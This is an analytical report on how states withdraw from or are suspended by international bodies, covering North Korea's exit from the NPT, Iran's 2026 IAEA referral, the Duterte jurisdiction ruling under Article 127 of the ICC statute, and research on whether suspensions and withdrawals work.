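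Talks among six governments began that August. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its weapons and return to the NPT at an early date, but the deal soon stalled, partly because the United States acted against a bank in Macau that handled North Korean money. The test in October 2006 was small, probably less than a kiloton, but it showed that North Korea could build a nuclear device.

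North Korea tested five more devices between 2009 and 2017, and the Council tightened its sanctions after each test. Since then Russia and China have protected North Korea from further penalties. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored compliance with the sanctions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more. The estimate is rough because inspectors have been out of the country since 2009, when North Korea expelled a small team that had returned two years earlier.

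### What North Korea gained by leaving

North Korea did much of the early work on its nuclear arsenal while it was a member of the treaty, so the arsenal cannot be blamed entirely on Article X. It started its reactor within about a year of joining and ran it for years before inspectors arrived. American intelligence agencies estimated in the 1990s that it might already have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs. In the late 1990s it also obtained centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from the network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan.

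North Korea built most of its arsenal after announcing its withdrawal. In 2003 it restarted the reactor and began extracting plutonium from about 8,000 spent fuel rods that inspectors had monitored since 1994. The rods contained roughly 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for perhaps four to six bombs. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a large uranium enrichment plant it had built at Yongbyon.

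North Korea removed the inspectors before it gave its second notice, and that was the important change for these later steps. It could have stayed in the NPT, kept the inspectors out and processed the same rods. Leaving gave it a legal argument that it no longer owed anyone an explanation, and perhaps made it easier for sympathetic governments to treat the problem as one for negotiation. The formal exit seems to have added little else. A stricter exit clause would therefore have helped only if governments had also been willing to act when North Korea expelled the inspectors.

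North Korea is also an imperfect example of a state using a treaty's benefits and then leaving. It had built the Yongbyon reactor mostly by itself, and the power reactors promised by the Soviet Union and later by the United States never arrived. It did benefit from fuel oil, toward which the United States contributed about $400 million, but it received the oil in exchange for freezing its plutonium program, which it did. The episode is some evidence for backing inspections with payments. It also suggests that once the oil stopped, the other parties had little left to withhold. The American government could reasonably argue that it should not have kept paying a state that was secretly enriching uranium.

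### Proposals to make leaving harder

European governments began circulating proposals to repair Article X in 2004. Amending the NPT was never realistic, because an amendment needs approval from a majority of the parties, including the five nuclear powers and every party on the IAEA's Board, and binds only the states that ratify it. Most proposals therefore tried to deter withdrawal without changing the treaty's text.

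The Security Council took up several of them in Resolution 1887, which it adopted unanimously in September 2009. The resolution affirmed that a state remains responsible for NPT violations it committed before leaving. This was the easiest repair to accept because the general law of treaties already supported it. It achieves little by itself, because the resolution provides for no court or automatic penalty, and an unenforced legal claim will probably not deter a state willing to build nuclear weapons.

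Another proposal would make a departing state return the nuclear material and equipment that other members had supplied. The Council encouraged exporters to write the right to demand this into their contracts, covering breaches of safeguards as well as withdrawal. Some already had, and since 1978 American law has generally required such a right in nuclear cooperation agreements with states that do not have nuclear weapons. But a supplier can hardly dismantle a radioactive reactor and ship it home if the government refuses to cooperate. The remedy would also not cover what a country has built itself, such as North Korea's reactor or most of Iran's centrifuges.

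Safeguards that outlast membership would deal with more of the problem. The standard safeguards agreement under the NPT lasts only as long as the state is a party, so leaving the treaty also ends inspections. The Council urged exporters to require that inspections continue on whatever they had supplied. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, proposed that the Council adopt a binding resolution in advance to keep any state found in breach under safeguards if it left. The Council has not adopted one. If safeguards continued after withdrawal, a government could still shut inspectors out, as North Korea did while it was a member, but it could no longer claim that leaving the treaty had made this legal.

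Some governments also wanted the Council to review every notice of withdrawal automatically. In Resolution 1887 the Council promised to address any notice "without delay", which would make it harder for the Council to stay silent for three months, as it did in 2003. The resolution commits the Council only to discussing a notice, and any permanent member can still veto a penalty. Canada and others also proposed an emergency meeting of all the treaty's members, but the members have never agreed to this.

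Many developing countries object to this whole approach. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states, has argued that withdrawal is a sovereign right and that attempts to restrict it reinterpret the treaty to the disadvantage of states without nuclear weapons. They also resent being asked for new concessions when the nuclear powers have made so little progress on disarmament. Automatic review would also give the main role to the Security Council, whose five permanent members are the five states the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. A government might reasonably hesitate to join a treaty on those terms, although nearly all governments have already joined this one.

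The treaty's review conferences could have adopted a common position on withdrawal, but the 2010 conference recorded only that members disagreed about how other international law affects the right to leave. Some governments kept trying to reach a common position. Eleven states that call themselves the Vienna Group of Ten listed "discouraging withdrawal" among their topics in *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a working paper for the 2026 conference.

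That conference ended on 22 May 2026 without adopting a final document, the third in a row to fail, so it added nothing to the rules on withdrawal. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the main obstacles included a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage on the attacks against its nuclear sites.

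At UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea wanted the text to keep a call for North Korea to give up its weapons, but Russia, supported by Iran, objected that "this issue is closed" (Sethi and Samudra, 2026). The final draft did not mention the denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). A state considering withdrawal could conclude that some of the remaining members will stop objecting if it holds out long enough.

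### The referral of Iran in September 2026

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970 and is the member most likely to invoke Article X next. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations by failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

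The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Board has to report a breach but faces no deadline, and it had put off reporting Iran three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council*. The report came about fifteen months after the finding.

By then the agency had lost track of much of Iran's nuclear material. Before the first attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons. That would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms remains at one site, but Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. It has allowed periodic visits to undamaged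 ones, such as the Bushehr power reactor.

Iran's last referral to the UN Security Council, in February 2006, led to sanctions that December, according to NIAC's *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*. New sanctions are unlikely this time. China and Russia can both veto any penalty, and they joined Iran in a statement that the new referral had no legal basis, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The older UN sanctions also came back into force in 2025, although Iran disputes this. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

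### The bills to leave the treaty

Iranian lawmakers have introduced several bills to leave the NPT. One group submitted a bill on 28 March 2026, during the second war. According to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, the bill would declare Iran's exit, repeal the law that implemented the 2015 nuclear deal, and support cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries, such as other members of BRICS. The lawmakers marked it for the fastest possible handling, but parliament had not met since the war began, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026).

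Lawmakers submitted another bill on 20 September, eleven days after the referral. The speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, had to approve it before parliament could debate it, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*. In October a member of parliament's national security committee said that lawmakers had signed ten such plans. Outside parliament, 32 former officials had also called for immediate withdrawal, the Iranian news site Tabnak reports.

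None of this amounts to notice under Article X. On 23 November the chairman of the national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, said that the bills were registered and that parliament would act quickly once Iran's leadership decided to leave, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The bills may be more useful to the government as a threat than as laws, because Iran can no longer bargain with the threat of leaving once it has left. President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that Iran would accept inspections as part of a diplomatic agreement, and the possibility of an exit gives the other side a reason to offer one.

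### Whether membership should have protected Iran's sites

Supporters of withdrawal say that Iran accepted inspections for decades and had its nuclear sites bombed anyway. Ebrahim Rezaei, the national security committee's spokesman, wrote on X that the treaty "has brought us no benefit", Tehran Times reported. In the same article, lawmakers call withdrawal the natural response to the safeguards' failure to protect those sites. Iran also has a better claim to "extraordinary events" than North Korea had in 1993, because the attacks directly concern the peaceful nuclear activities that the treaty is supposed to allow.

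The NPT provides no penalty for a member that attacks another member's inspected sites. It also contains no promise to defend members' facilities, and inspections exist to reassure other countries. Western governments can point out that Iran was already in breach when the bombing began, but a finding by the IAEA's Board does not authorize anyone to use force. At the 2026 conference, even a general appeal to refrain from attacking inspected sites left both sides dissatisfied. The United States opposed naming the attacks on Iran, and Iran objected when the text left them out. If a club cannot restrain its most powerful members, weaker ones will see less reason to stay and follow the rules.

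Leaving would not necessarily make Iran safer. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, accepts the complaint about double standards but wants Iran to stay in the treaty. In a Middle East Policy article summarized by Tabnak, he argues that leaving to build a weapon could expose Iran to more attacks before it had a credible deterrent. North Korea took a similar risk in 2003, but its artillery could reach Seoul, and its enemies thought it might already have a bomb or two. Iran has shown no comparable deterrent, and formal notice would give the United States and Israel three months' warning. Iran may therefore be safer remaining a member while keeping inspectors away from the bombed sites, as it does now, and a stricter exit clause would not prevent this.

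## Obligations that survive withdrawal from the International Criminal Court

Inspections under the NPT end when a state leaves the treaty, but some obligations under the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC) continue after a state withdraws. The Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression when their own countries cannot or will not. Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, took his country out of the Court in March 2019, while its prosecutor was looking into killings in his campaign against illegal drugs. He went on trial at the Court for some of those killings on 30 November 2026.

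A member state or the UN Security Council can refer a situation to the prosecutor. The prosecutor can also act without a referral, but must first carry out a preliminary examination (an initial review of the available information) and then ask a panel of judges to authorize an investigation. The Duterte case depended on how far this process had to get before the Philippines left.

### What Article 127 preserves

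Article 127 of the Rome Statute, the Court's 1998 founding treaty, lets a member leave by writing to the UN secretary-general. Unlike under the NPT, the state doesn't have to give a reason. Its exit takes effect a year after the notice arrives, or later if the notice says so. The state remains a full member until then, so the Court can also try crimes committed during the notice period.

Three rules then apply after the exit:

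1. The state keeps the obligations that arose while it was a member, including any money it owes.
2. It must continue to cooperate with criminal investigations and proceedings that began before the exit took effect, if it had a duty to cooperate with them.
3. The Court may continue to consider "any matter which was already under consideration" before that date.

The second and third rules have different triggers. A "matter under consideration" might be less formal than a criminal investigation. If so, the Court could keep its power to try someone even though the state no longer had to help. The drafters did not define the phrase, and the Court's appeals judges did not decide what it meant for the Philippines until 2026.

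### How far each case had got before the exit

Burundi was the first state to leave the Court, and the Philippines was the second. Burundi's government had been facing a preliminary examination of killings and torture that followed President Pierre Nkurunziza's 2015 decision to seek a third term.

| Step | Burundi | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor opens a preliminary examination | 25 April 2016 | 8 February 2018 |
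| State gives notice of withdrawal | 27 October 2016 | 17 March 2018 |
| Prosecutor asks judges to authorize an investigation | 5 September 2017 | 24 May 2021 |
| Judges authorize it | 25 October 2017 | 15 September 2021 |
| Exit takes effect | 27 October 2017 | 17 March 2019 |

The judges authorized the Burundi investigation two days before the country's withdrawal took effect. Opinio Juris' *A Not So Clean Break* (2026) points out that the prosecutor had also formally requested it before Burundi left, so the Court could conclude that it kept jurisdiction over crimes committed while Burundi was a member. When the Philippines' withdrawal took effect, only a preliminary examination was open, and the prosecutor didn't request an investigation until more than two years later.

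The Philippine government argued in 2021 that the Court had lost jurisdiction. In July 2023 the appeals judges declined to decide the point because they thought the government had not raised it properly. The question remained open until Duterte, by then in custody, challenged the Court's jurisdiction himself in May 2025.

### The defence's reading and the October 2025 decision

Duterte's lawyers relied mainly on Articles 12 and 13. Unless the Security Council has referred the case, Article 12 lets the Court exercise jurisdiction if the state where the crime took place or the accused's state is a party to the treaty. Article 13 lists the ways a case can start. The lawyers argued that the present tense in Article 12 means the state must still be a member when the Court opens an investigation. By September 2021, the Philippines had been out for two and a half years. They read Article 127 as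 allowing the Court only to continue an investigation it has already opened.

They also made three fallback arguments. The first was that a preliminary examination is too informal to count as a "matter under consideration", since the prosecutor can open one at will and need not announce it. They added that the French text uses *affaires*, a narrower word than "matter". The second was that "the Court" in this part of Article 127 means the judges and not the prosecutor. The third was that the notice year had given the prosecutor enough time to request an investigation, and that the judges should have demanded an explanation for the delay.

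On 23 October 2025 the pre-trial judges agreed with the defence that a state must normally be a member when the prosecutor starts an investigation. But they treated Article 127 as a special rule for states that withdraw, and held that it preserved the Court's jurisdiction because the preliminary examination had begun before the Philippines left. The Court could therefore try Duterte for crimes allegedly committed in the Philippines while it was a member.

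The prosecutor supported the result but wanted a broader rule. He argued that it was enough that the state was a member when the crime took place, and that the present tense in Article 12 might be a drafting convenience or even an oversight.

### How the appeals judges balanced exit and responsibility

The appeals judges upheld the decision on 22 April 2026. In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026), all five judges rejected the defence's main argument about Article 127, but one dissented on whether a preliminary examination was enough.

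The judges did not accept the prosecutor's broader rule either. Article 12 was perhaps the most difficult compromise in the treaty negotiations, so they would not assume that its wording was accidental. They also reasoned that the right to leave would mean little if the Court could exercise jurisdiction over a former member indefinitely. But a government should not be able to escape by giving notice as soon as it learns that the prosecutor is examining alleged crimes. The judges concluded that Article 127 balances these concerns by letting the Court finish what it has already taken up.

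The majority then held that the preliminary examination in the Philippines qualified. The treaty provides for such examinations, and the prosecutor has to complete one before requesting an investigation on her own initiative. She had also announced this one publicly and taken several procedural steps, some of which involved rulings by judges. The majority saw the examination and the investigation as two parts of one procedure, so the investigation could follow even after the Philippines had withdrawn. The prosecutor's office counted as "the Court" because the treaty lists it as one of the Court's four organs. The French wording did not help Duterte because the Vienna Convention requires judges to reconcile different language versions in light of the treaty's purpose, not to choose the narrowest.

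This judgment favored the prosecutor, but it also limits what the Court can do about former members. If she had not opened an examination or investigation before 17 March 2019, the Court probably could not have tried Duterte for any of the killings without a Security Council referral or the Philippines' consent. The European Court of Human Rights faces no such limit in its cases against Russia. ICC judges had seemed to favor a similar approach in the Burundi case, when they wrote that the exercise of jurisdiction had no time limit as such, but the appeals judges in Duterte's case said the facts there were different.

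A government that expects to be investigated therefore has a reason to leave before the prosecutor opens an examination. The prosecutor has a reason to open one as soon as a withdrawal notice arrives, since the rule seems to cover any matter the Court begins considering before the withdrawal takes effect. A club could avoid this race by making liability depend on when the breach happened rather than when the examination began.

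### The dissent

*Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze* (2026) argued that a situation is under the Court's consideration only once judges have authorized an investigation. Lordkipanidze acknowledged that a state might leave to shield particular people, but he thought the one-year notice period already dealt with this risk because it gave the prosecutor time to complete an examination and request an investigation, and judges time to rule. Without that limit, he warned, the Court could start exercising jurisdiction over a former member indefinitely, which would make Article 127 meaningless.

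He has a point about the lack of a deadline. The majority wrote that states can leave "within a clear timeline" but did not say how long an examination that survives withdrawal may last. In this case, the prosecutor's request came 26 months after the exit.

His confidence in a single year is harder to share. The Burundi case took exactly eighteen months from the start of the examination to the judges' approval, and it only just met the deadline. Other preliminary examinations have been far slower, and the one on Afghanistan took about ten years before the prosecutor requested an investigation. A withdrawing government can also slow the work by refusing to help. A fixed period after the exit for finishing open matters, perhaps three years, would address much of the concern on both sides. The judges could not create such a period, but a new treaty could include one.

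### The charges and the trial

On 23 April 2026, the day after the appeal judgment, pre-trial judges unanimously confirmed three counts of crimes against humanity. The ICC (2026) later announced that Duterte was fit to stand trial, based on an independent expert panel's findings. The trial opened on schedule on 30 November, and he pleaded not guilty. The charges cover 84 murders and two attempted murders, according to CBS News' *Philippines ex-President Rodrigo Duterte goes on trial for the alleged mass killing*.

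Prosecutors present these as a sample of up to 30,000 killings, while Philippine law enforcement agencies have acknowledged 6,252 deaths. Duterte's lawyers deny that the state had a policy of killing. Daily Maverick's *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte goes on trial at ICC* (2026) reports that more than 500 relatives of alleged victims will have lawyers in court and that a verdict is unlikely before 2028.

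Because the Philippines withdrew, the Court can't try Duterte for anything that happened there after 16 March 2019, although he remained president for another three years.

### Why Duterte reached The Hague and no Burundian has

The Court has no police, so it needs governments to arrest suspects. Duterte's government refused to cooperate. Ferdinand Marcos Jr. succeeded him in 2022, with Duterte's daughter Sara as his running mate, and also maintained that the Court had no jurisdiction. Then the two families fell out. In February 2025 the lower house of parliament impeached Sara Duterte, the vice president. On 11 March police arrested her father at Manila airport, and by the next day he was in The Hague.

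Marcos said his government was responding to a request from Interpol, the international police organization, and still did not accept the Court's jurisdiction. A Philippine law on international crimes allows the authorities to surrender a suspect to an international court, so the government could hand him over without conceding that Article 127 required it. The Philippine Supreme Court had said in 2021 that withdrawal did not cancel the country's existing duties to the Court, but this had not led to an arrest. The political feud seems to be the main reason for the change.

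The pre-trial judges had treated the surrender as a sign that the Philippines still considered the matter before the Court. The appeals judges called this a factual error, because Philippine officials had continued to deny jurisdiction, but said it did not affect the result. The appeals judges did not decide whether the country had a duty to hand Duterte over. That duty would be open to dispute, since the second rule in Article 127 covers only investigations and proceedings that began before the exit, and judges did not authorize this investigation until 2021.

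Burundi's duty to cooperate is clearer, because the judges authorized the investigation while Burundi was still a member. Yet no suspect from Burundi has been sent to The Hague. Nkurunziza died in 2020, but his party stayed in power and has little reason to help investigate what happened under its own rule. The comparison is imperfect, because seven years after authorizing the investigation the Court had still not published an arrest warrant, so it isn't clear whom Burundi would have had to surrender.

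Even so, only the case with the weaker legal basis has produced a trial. Obligations that survive withdrawal can matter most after a change of government, when new leaders may have their own reasons to honor them. Surrendering a suspect is also difficult to undo. If an ally of Duterte won the next presidential election, the new government could stop helping with witnesses and evidence, but it could not bring Duterte home from a Dutch prison by itself.

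### Governments that changed their minds before leaving

The one-year notice period also gives a country time to reconsider. Article 127 does not mention taking back a notice, but the Vienna Convention's default rule allows it, and the UN has accepted such reversals.

Gambia and South Africa gave notice in the autumn of 2016, around the same time as Burundi. Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, lost an election that December and left the country in January under threat of military intervention by its neighbors. The new government revoked the notice on 10 February 2017. In South Africa, a court ruled that giving notice without parliament's approval was unconstitutional, and the government revoked the notice on 7 March. It introduced a bill to leave with parliament's consent but later dropped the plan.

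Hungary came much closer to leaving. Viktor Orbán's government announced its withdrawal in April 2025 while hosting the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who was under an ICC arrest warrant over alleged crimes in Gaza. Hungary was still a member, so it had a duty to arrest him, but it did not. ICC judges later found that it had broken this duty and referred the matter to the other members. The exit was due to take effect on 2 June 2026. After Orbán lost the April 2026 election, the new parliament cancelled the withdrawal in late May, as Opinio Juris notes.

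If the notice period had been three months, as in the NPT, Hungary and South Africa would already have left the Court when they changed their minds, and Gambia's notice period would have ended the day it revoked its notice. All three could have applied to rejoin, but under Article 11 of the Rome Statute the Court could normally have tried only crimes committed after they rejoined, unless their governments made a special declaration accepting its jurisdiction for the time they were outside.

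A one-year notice period helps prevent withdrawal mostly in countries where an election or a court can intervene. In Gambia and Hungary, voters replaced the leaders who wanted to leave, and in South Africa a court stopped the government. Burundi and the Philippines kept the same leaders throughout the year, and both left. A long notice period would also give a dangerous defector more time, so a club might want to suspend some of a departing member's benefits during that period.

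Two other efforts to leave are still pending:

- **Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger.** The military governments of these three Sahel states announced in September 2025 that they were leaving with immediate effect. Article 127 does not allow this, because the year starts only when the UN secretary-general receives a written notice. The National's *US sanctions entire ICC for first time in Trump escalation* (2026) still counted 125 member states in October 2026. That figure seems to include all three, so their exit had apparently not taken effect after more than a year.
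- **Venezuela.** Its government began its exit in July 2026. If the UN received a formal notice that month, Venezuela will remain a member until at least July 2027.

The Court has full investigations open in Mali and Venezuela, and these should continue after a withdrawal even on the dissenting judge's stricter reading. Burkina Faso and Niger have no publicly known investigation. If they leave before the prosecutor takes up any matter there, the Court may never be able to act on crimes committed during their membership unless the Security Council refers them or a later government consents.

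### American sanctions and the Court's ability to act

The United States never joined the Court, rejects its authority over Americans and objects to its arrest warrant for Netanyahu. In September 2026 President Trump called on all members to withdraw. On 9 October his government imposed sanctions on the Court as a whole, after penalizing more than a dozen of its judges and prosecutors, according to CBS News' *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court, vowing to dismantle it "brick by brick"* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio also warned allies that rely on American troops for their defense to bring the Court under control.

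The sanctions block the Court's assets in the United States and give American companies and individuals six months to end their business with it. Gulf News' *US sanctions on ICC* explains that the sanctions could cut off the Court's banking, insurance and software, including Microsoft products. The Court might then struggle to pay its staff, send investigators abroad, protect witnesses or run its detention unit. The six months end around April 2027, when the Duterte trial will probably still be under way.

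So far the sanctions have not stopped that trial, and the acting chief prosecutor, Mame Mandiaye Niang, says the Court is looking for alternatives to American suppliers. But the duties in Article 127 are useful only while the Court can investigate and hold trials. An outside power could therefore weaken those duties by hampering the Court, even if no member leaves.

European governments could respond with an EU law that can forbid European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, has asked the European Commission to prepare to use it for the Court. The law might keep some European suppliers working with the Court, but banks and other companies that do a lot of business in America could still decide the risk is too great.

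## What the cases have in common and what statistical studies add

The International Criminal Court needs governments to arrest its suspects, and the other clubs also depend on what their members are willing to do. The table compares eleven episodes by who decided, what the member lost, which duties it kept and how it could return.

| Case | Who decided | What the member lost | Duties that remained | Way back | Outcome |
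|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, G8, 2014 | The other seven members, by agreement | Summits with the other leaders | None that were binding | Vague conditions; all seven must agree | Kept Crimea; still out |
| South Africa, G20, 2026 | The United States, as host | A year of meetings | None that were binding | A new host | In talks with Britain about 2027 |
| Russia, Council of Europe, 2022 | Committee of Ministers, by two-thirds | Membership | Court judgments on conduct up to September 2022; arrears | A new application | Ignores the judgments |
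| Hungary, EU, 2022 | Governments by qualified majority, and the Commission | Billions of euros | All treaty duties | Listed reforms | Some reforms, then many more under a new government |
| Honduras, OAS, 2009 | Two-thirds of all members | Its seat, plus aid from individual governments | All Charter duties | A two-thirds vote | Settlement and return in 2011 |
| Nicaragua, OAS, 2021 | Nicaragua, with two years' notice | Its seat | Duties under other treaties | Joining again | Left in 2023; repression continues |
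| South Africa, UN General Assembly, 1974 | A majority of the Assembly | Its seat there | Membership duties | Accepted credentials | Returned in 1994, after apartheid |
| Russia, FATF, 2023 | The members, by consensus | Its seat at meetings | Standards and dues | No published steps | Still suspended |
| Republic of Congo, Kimberley Process, 2004 | The Kimberley Process, after a review visit | The legal diamond market | None under the scheme | Better controls, then readmission | Readmitted in 2007 |
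| North Korea, NPT, 2003 | North Korea, with one day's notice by its own count | Little, since the fuel oil had already stopped | Responsibility for earlier breaches; later Security Council orders | Disputed | Built nuclear weapons |
| Philippines, ICC, 2018 | The Philippines, with one year's notice | Its say in running the Court | Matters already under consideration | Joining again | Duterte on trial since November 2026 |

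### Patterns and exceptions

Penalties worked best on governments that needed what the club withheld and could not easily get it elsewhere. Congo needed a legal market for its diamonds, and Honduras needed aid. Russia could do without the G8, and Cuba could do without the OAS while the Soviet Union was buying its sugar.

However, the people who lose a benefit are not always the ones who can change the policy. Miners and licensed traders bore much of the cost when the Central African Republic lost its diamond exports, while armed groups could smuggle. Orbán's government let about €2 billion lapse without making the changes the Commission wanted. Conversely, the United States has twice paid enough of its UN debt to keep its vote in the General Assembly, though it hardly depends on that vote.

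Allies protected members wherever the rules let them block a decision. Poland and Hungary each promised to veto a finding against the other, and Venezuela's friends in the OAS kept its critics short of a two-thirds majority. Allies could do much less where they had no way to block a decision. Three vetoes in the Security Council saved South Africa from expulsion in 1974, but it still lost its seat in the General Assembly. Allies also consider how a penalty would affect them, which is probably why the other BRICS members of FATF accepted Russia's suspension but reportedly resisted a blacklisting.

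Most members that returned in good standing, including Greece, South Africa, Honduras and Libya, did so under a new government. Hungary also recovered most of its money under a new government. New leaders can blame the old ones for the breach, and they often want recognition or money. It is much harder to show that a penalty helped remove the old leaders. A club's conditions may therefore matter most as an offer to the next government, which is a good reason to write them down clearly. But a change of government isn't always necessary. Congo repaired its diamond controls under the same president, and Russia regained its vote in the Council of Europe's Assembly in 2019 without a new government or any concession on Crimea.

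Great powers have often escaped rules that smaller members had to follow. In 1965 the Soviet Union kept its vote in the General Assembly despite the kind of debt for which small states lose their vote. American threats to leave and stop paying helped Israel keep its seat in two organizations. The main exception is Russia's expulsion from the Council of Europe. Russia had no veto there and almost every other member wanted it out, though removing it proved much easier than making it comply.

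### Which states organizations suspend

Eleven well-known episodes cannot show how often suspension works. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas have tried to find out using data on 534 international organizations and 198 countries. According to Good Authority, their dataset records 488 exits between 1914 and 2022, made up of 387 withdrawals and 101 suspensions. They relied mainly on news reports, and also consulted archives, organizations' websites and staff.

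The dataset covers only formal organizations as political scientists define them, so it leaves out the G7 and the UN Human Rights Council. It would also exclude North Korea's exit from the NPT and Russia's suspension from FATF. The statistics therefore do not cover many of the cases in the table.

Almost 70 percent of the suspensions followed democratic backsliding, such as a coup, a seriously flawed election or a sharp decline in human rights. Suspensions became more common from the late 1990s, peaked in 2013 and then declined until 2022.

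Only some governments that backslide are suspended. Suspension is less likely for a country that is allied with a regional power, has a lot of oil or has a large economy, which fits what the cases suggest about allies and great powers. Suspension is more likely in organizations with more democratic members, but the Arab League is an exception. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, recall being puzzled when the League's mostly autocratic governments suspended Libya and Syria in 2011 for violence against protesters.

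A suspension clause does not guarantee that an organization will use it. *Regional Organization Rules on Membership Suspension* (Hardt and Sasley, 2018) compares the rules of the African Union, the Arab League, the EU, the OAS and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The African Union has used suspension far more than the other four. It suspended the Central African Republic in 2013 and Guinea in 2021, for example, both after armed takeovers. ASEAN has never formally suspended a member, though it has kept Myanmar's military leaders out of its summits since the 2021 coup.

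The wording of the rules probably explains part of the difference. The African Union's founding treaty bars governments that take power by unconstitutional means, and a coup is easy to recognize. ASEAN's charter refers a "serious breach" to its heads of government, who normally decide by consensus. African leaders may also have an interest in punishing coups because any of them could be the next target.

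### What suspension does to a member

The most detailed estimates of suspension's effects come from *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding*, a January draft by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024). The draft counts 104 suspensions, slightly more than the later total, and excludes those for unpaid dues. It measures reputation using the country ratings that Political Risk Services, a commercial firm, produces for investors. Those ratings limit this part of the analysis to 1984 to 2017, so the estimates are based on fewer suspensions than the dataset contains.

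A coup can frighten investors even if no organization responds to it, so von Borzyskowski and Vabulas compare each country with itself over time and control for its previous year's rating, its economy, and any backsliding or war. They estimate that suspension lowers a country's political risk score by 2.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, where a lower score means more risk. This is 18 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. The rating for investment conditions, which runs from 0 to 12, falls by 0.28 points, or 12 percent of a standard deviation.

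They then check these results with a two-stage model. The first stage estimates which countries are likely to commit a violation, and the second estimates the effect of suspension, accounting for that likelihood. The fall in the political risk score remains statistically significant, but the fall in the investment rating doesn't. The evidence that suspension hurts investor confidence is therefore weaker than the evidence that it lowers the overall score.

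Even the overall result may be partly due to the coup rather than the suspension. The first stage predicts who breaks the rules, not which rule-breakers an organization punishes. The control for backsliding records only whether it happened, not how bad it was. If organizations mostly suspend the worst offenders, some of the damage from a particularly violent coup could look like an effect of suspension. The overall score also includes ratings for democratic accountability and the military's role in politics, which a coup would lower directly.

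The effect appears in poorer countries, but there is no sign of it in richer ones. It also appears in countries that mix democratic and autocratic features, but not in full democracies or autocracies. An average across all suspended states is therefore a poor guide to what suspension would do to a rich or powerful one.

Suspended countries are also more likely to face later sanctions from the UN Security Council, regional organizations or individual governments. For example, three organizations suspended Guinea-Bissau in April 2012, and the Security Council imposed sanctions in May. A suspension may make it easier for other bodies to act, but in this case the Council and the three organizations could all have been reacting to the same coup. The controls listed for the statistical test cover wars, wealth, aid and alliances, but don't separately measure whether a country had a coup that year.

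The results on reform are more discouraging. Suspension had no measurable effect on a country's level of democracy, the time until its next election or the intensity of civil war. Human rights were worse in suspended countries, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think the crisis that led to the suspension is a more likely cause than the suspension itself. They had no data on smaller steps, such as lifting a state of emergency or appointing a transitional government, so suspension may still produce them. After West African governments suspended Guinea over its 2021 coup, its military rulers presented a charter for a return to civilian rule but had made no deeper reforms by early 2024.

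Almost 80 percent of suspended states eventually return, but some clubs readmit members that have changed very little, so the figure doesn't measure how often suspension works. The Arab League took Syria back in 2023 with the same president and unchanged institutions. Other members may have grown tired of the dispute or wanted something else from the government.

### How often states leave and come back

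Withdrawals are more common than suspensions but still rare. The 387 in the dataset average three or four a year across all countries and organizations. They involved 127 countries but only 90 organizations, so most organizations have never had a member withdraw. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that the rate has not risen in recent years.

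Some researchers argue that withdrawal is usually a way of bargaining. A government is more likely to leave when its preferences have moved away from those of the other members, or when its power is declining and it expects to have less influence later. About two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate change. By some calculations, governments don't follow through on about 90 percent of their threats to leave. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, but it stayed after winning lower costs.

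Neither populism nor nationalism predicts withdrawal over the whole period. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also find no link between withdrawal and strong enforcement, which would be good news for anyone designing a strict club, but the question is not settled. In its review of earlier research, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) cites one study that found more withdrawals from organizations with greater authority and another that found no relationship. Counting exits would also miss any governments that refused to join a strict club in the first place.

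About half of the states that withdraw later return, though the survival study, whose main data end in 2014, puts the figure at 40 percent. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, twice and returned both times, and its third exit is due to take effect on 31 December 2026. Returns can take a long time. The first American absence lasted about two decades, which would be a serious gap in an agreement that needed everyone's cooperation to control a danger.

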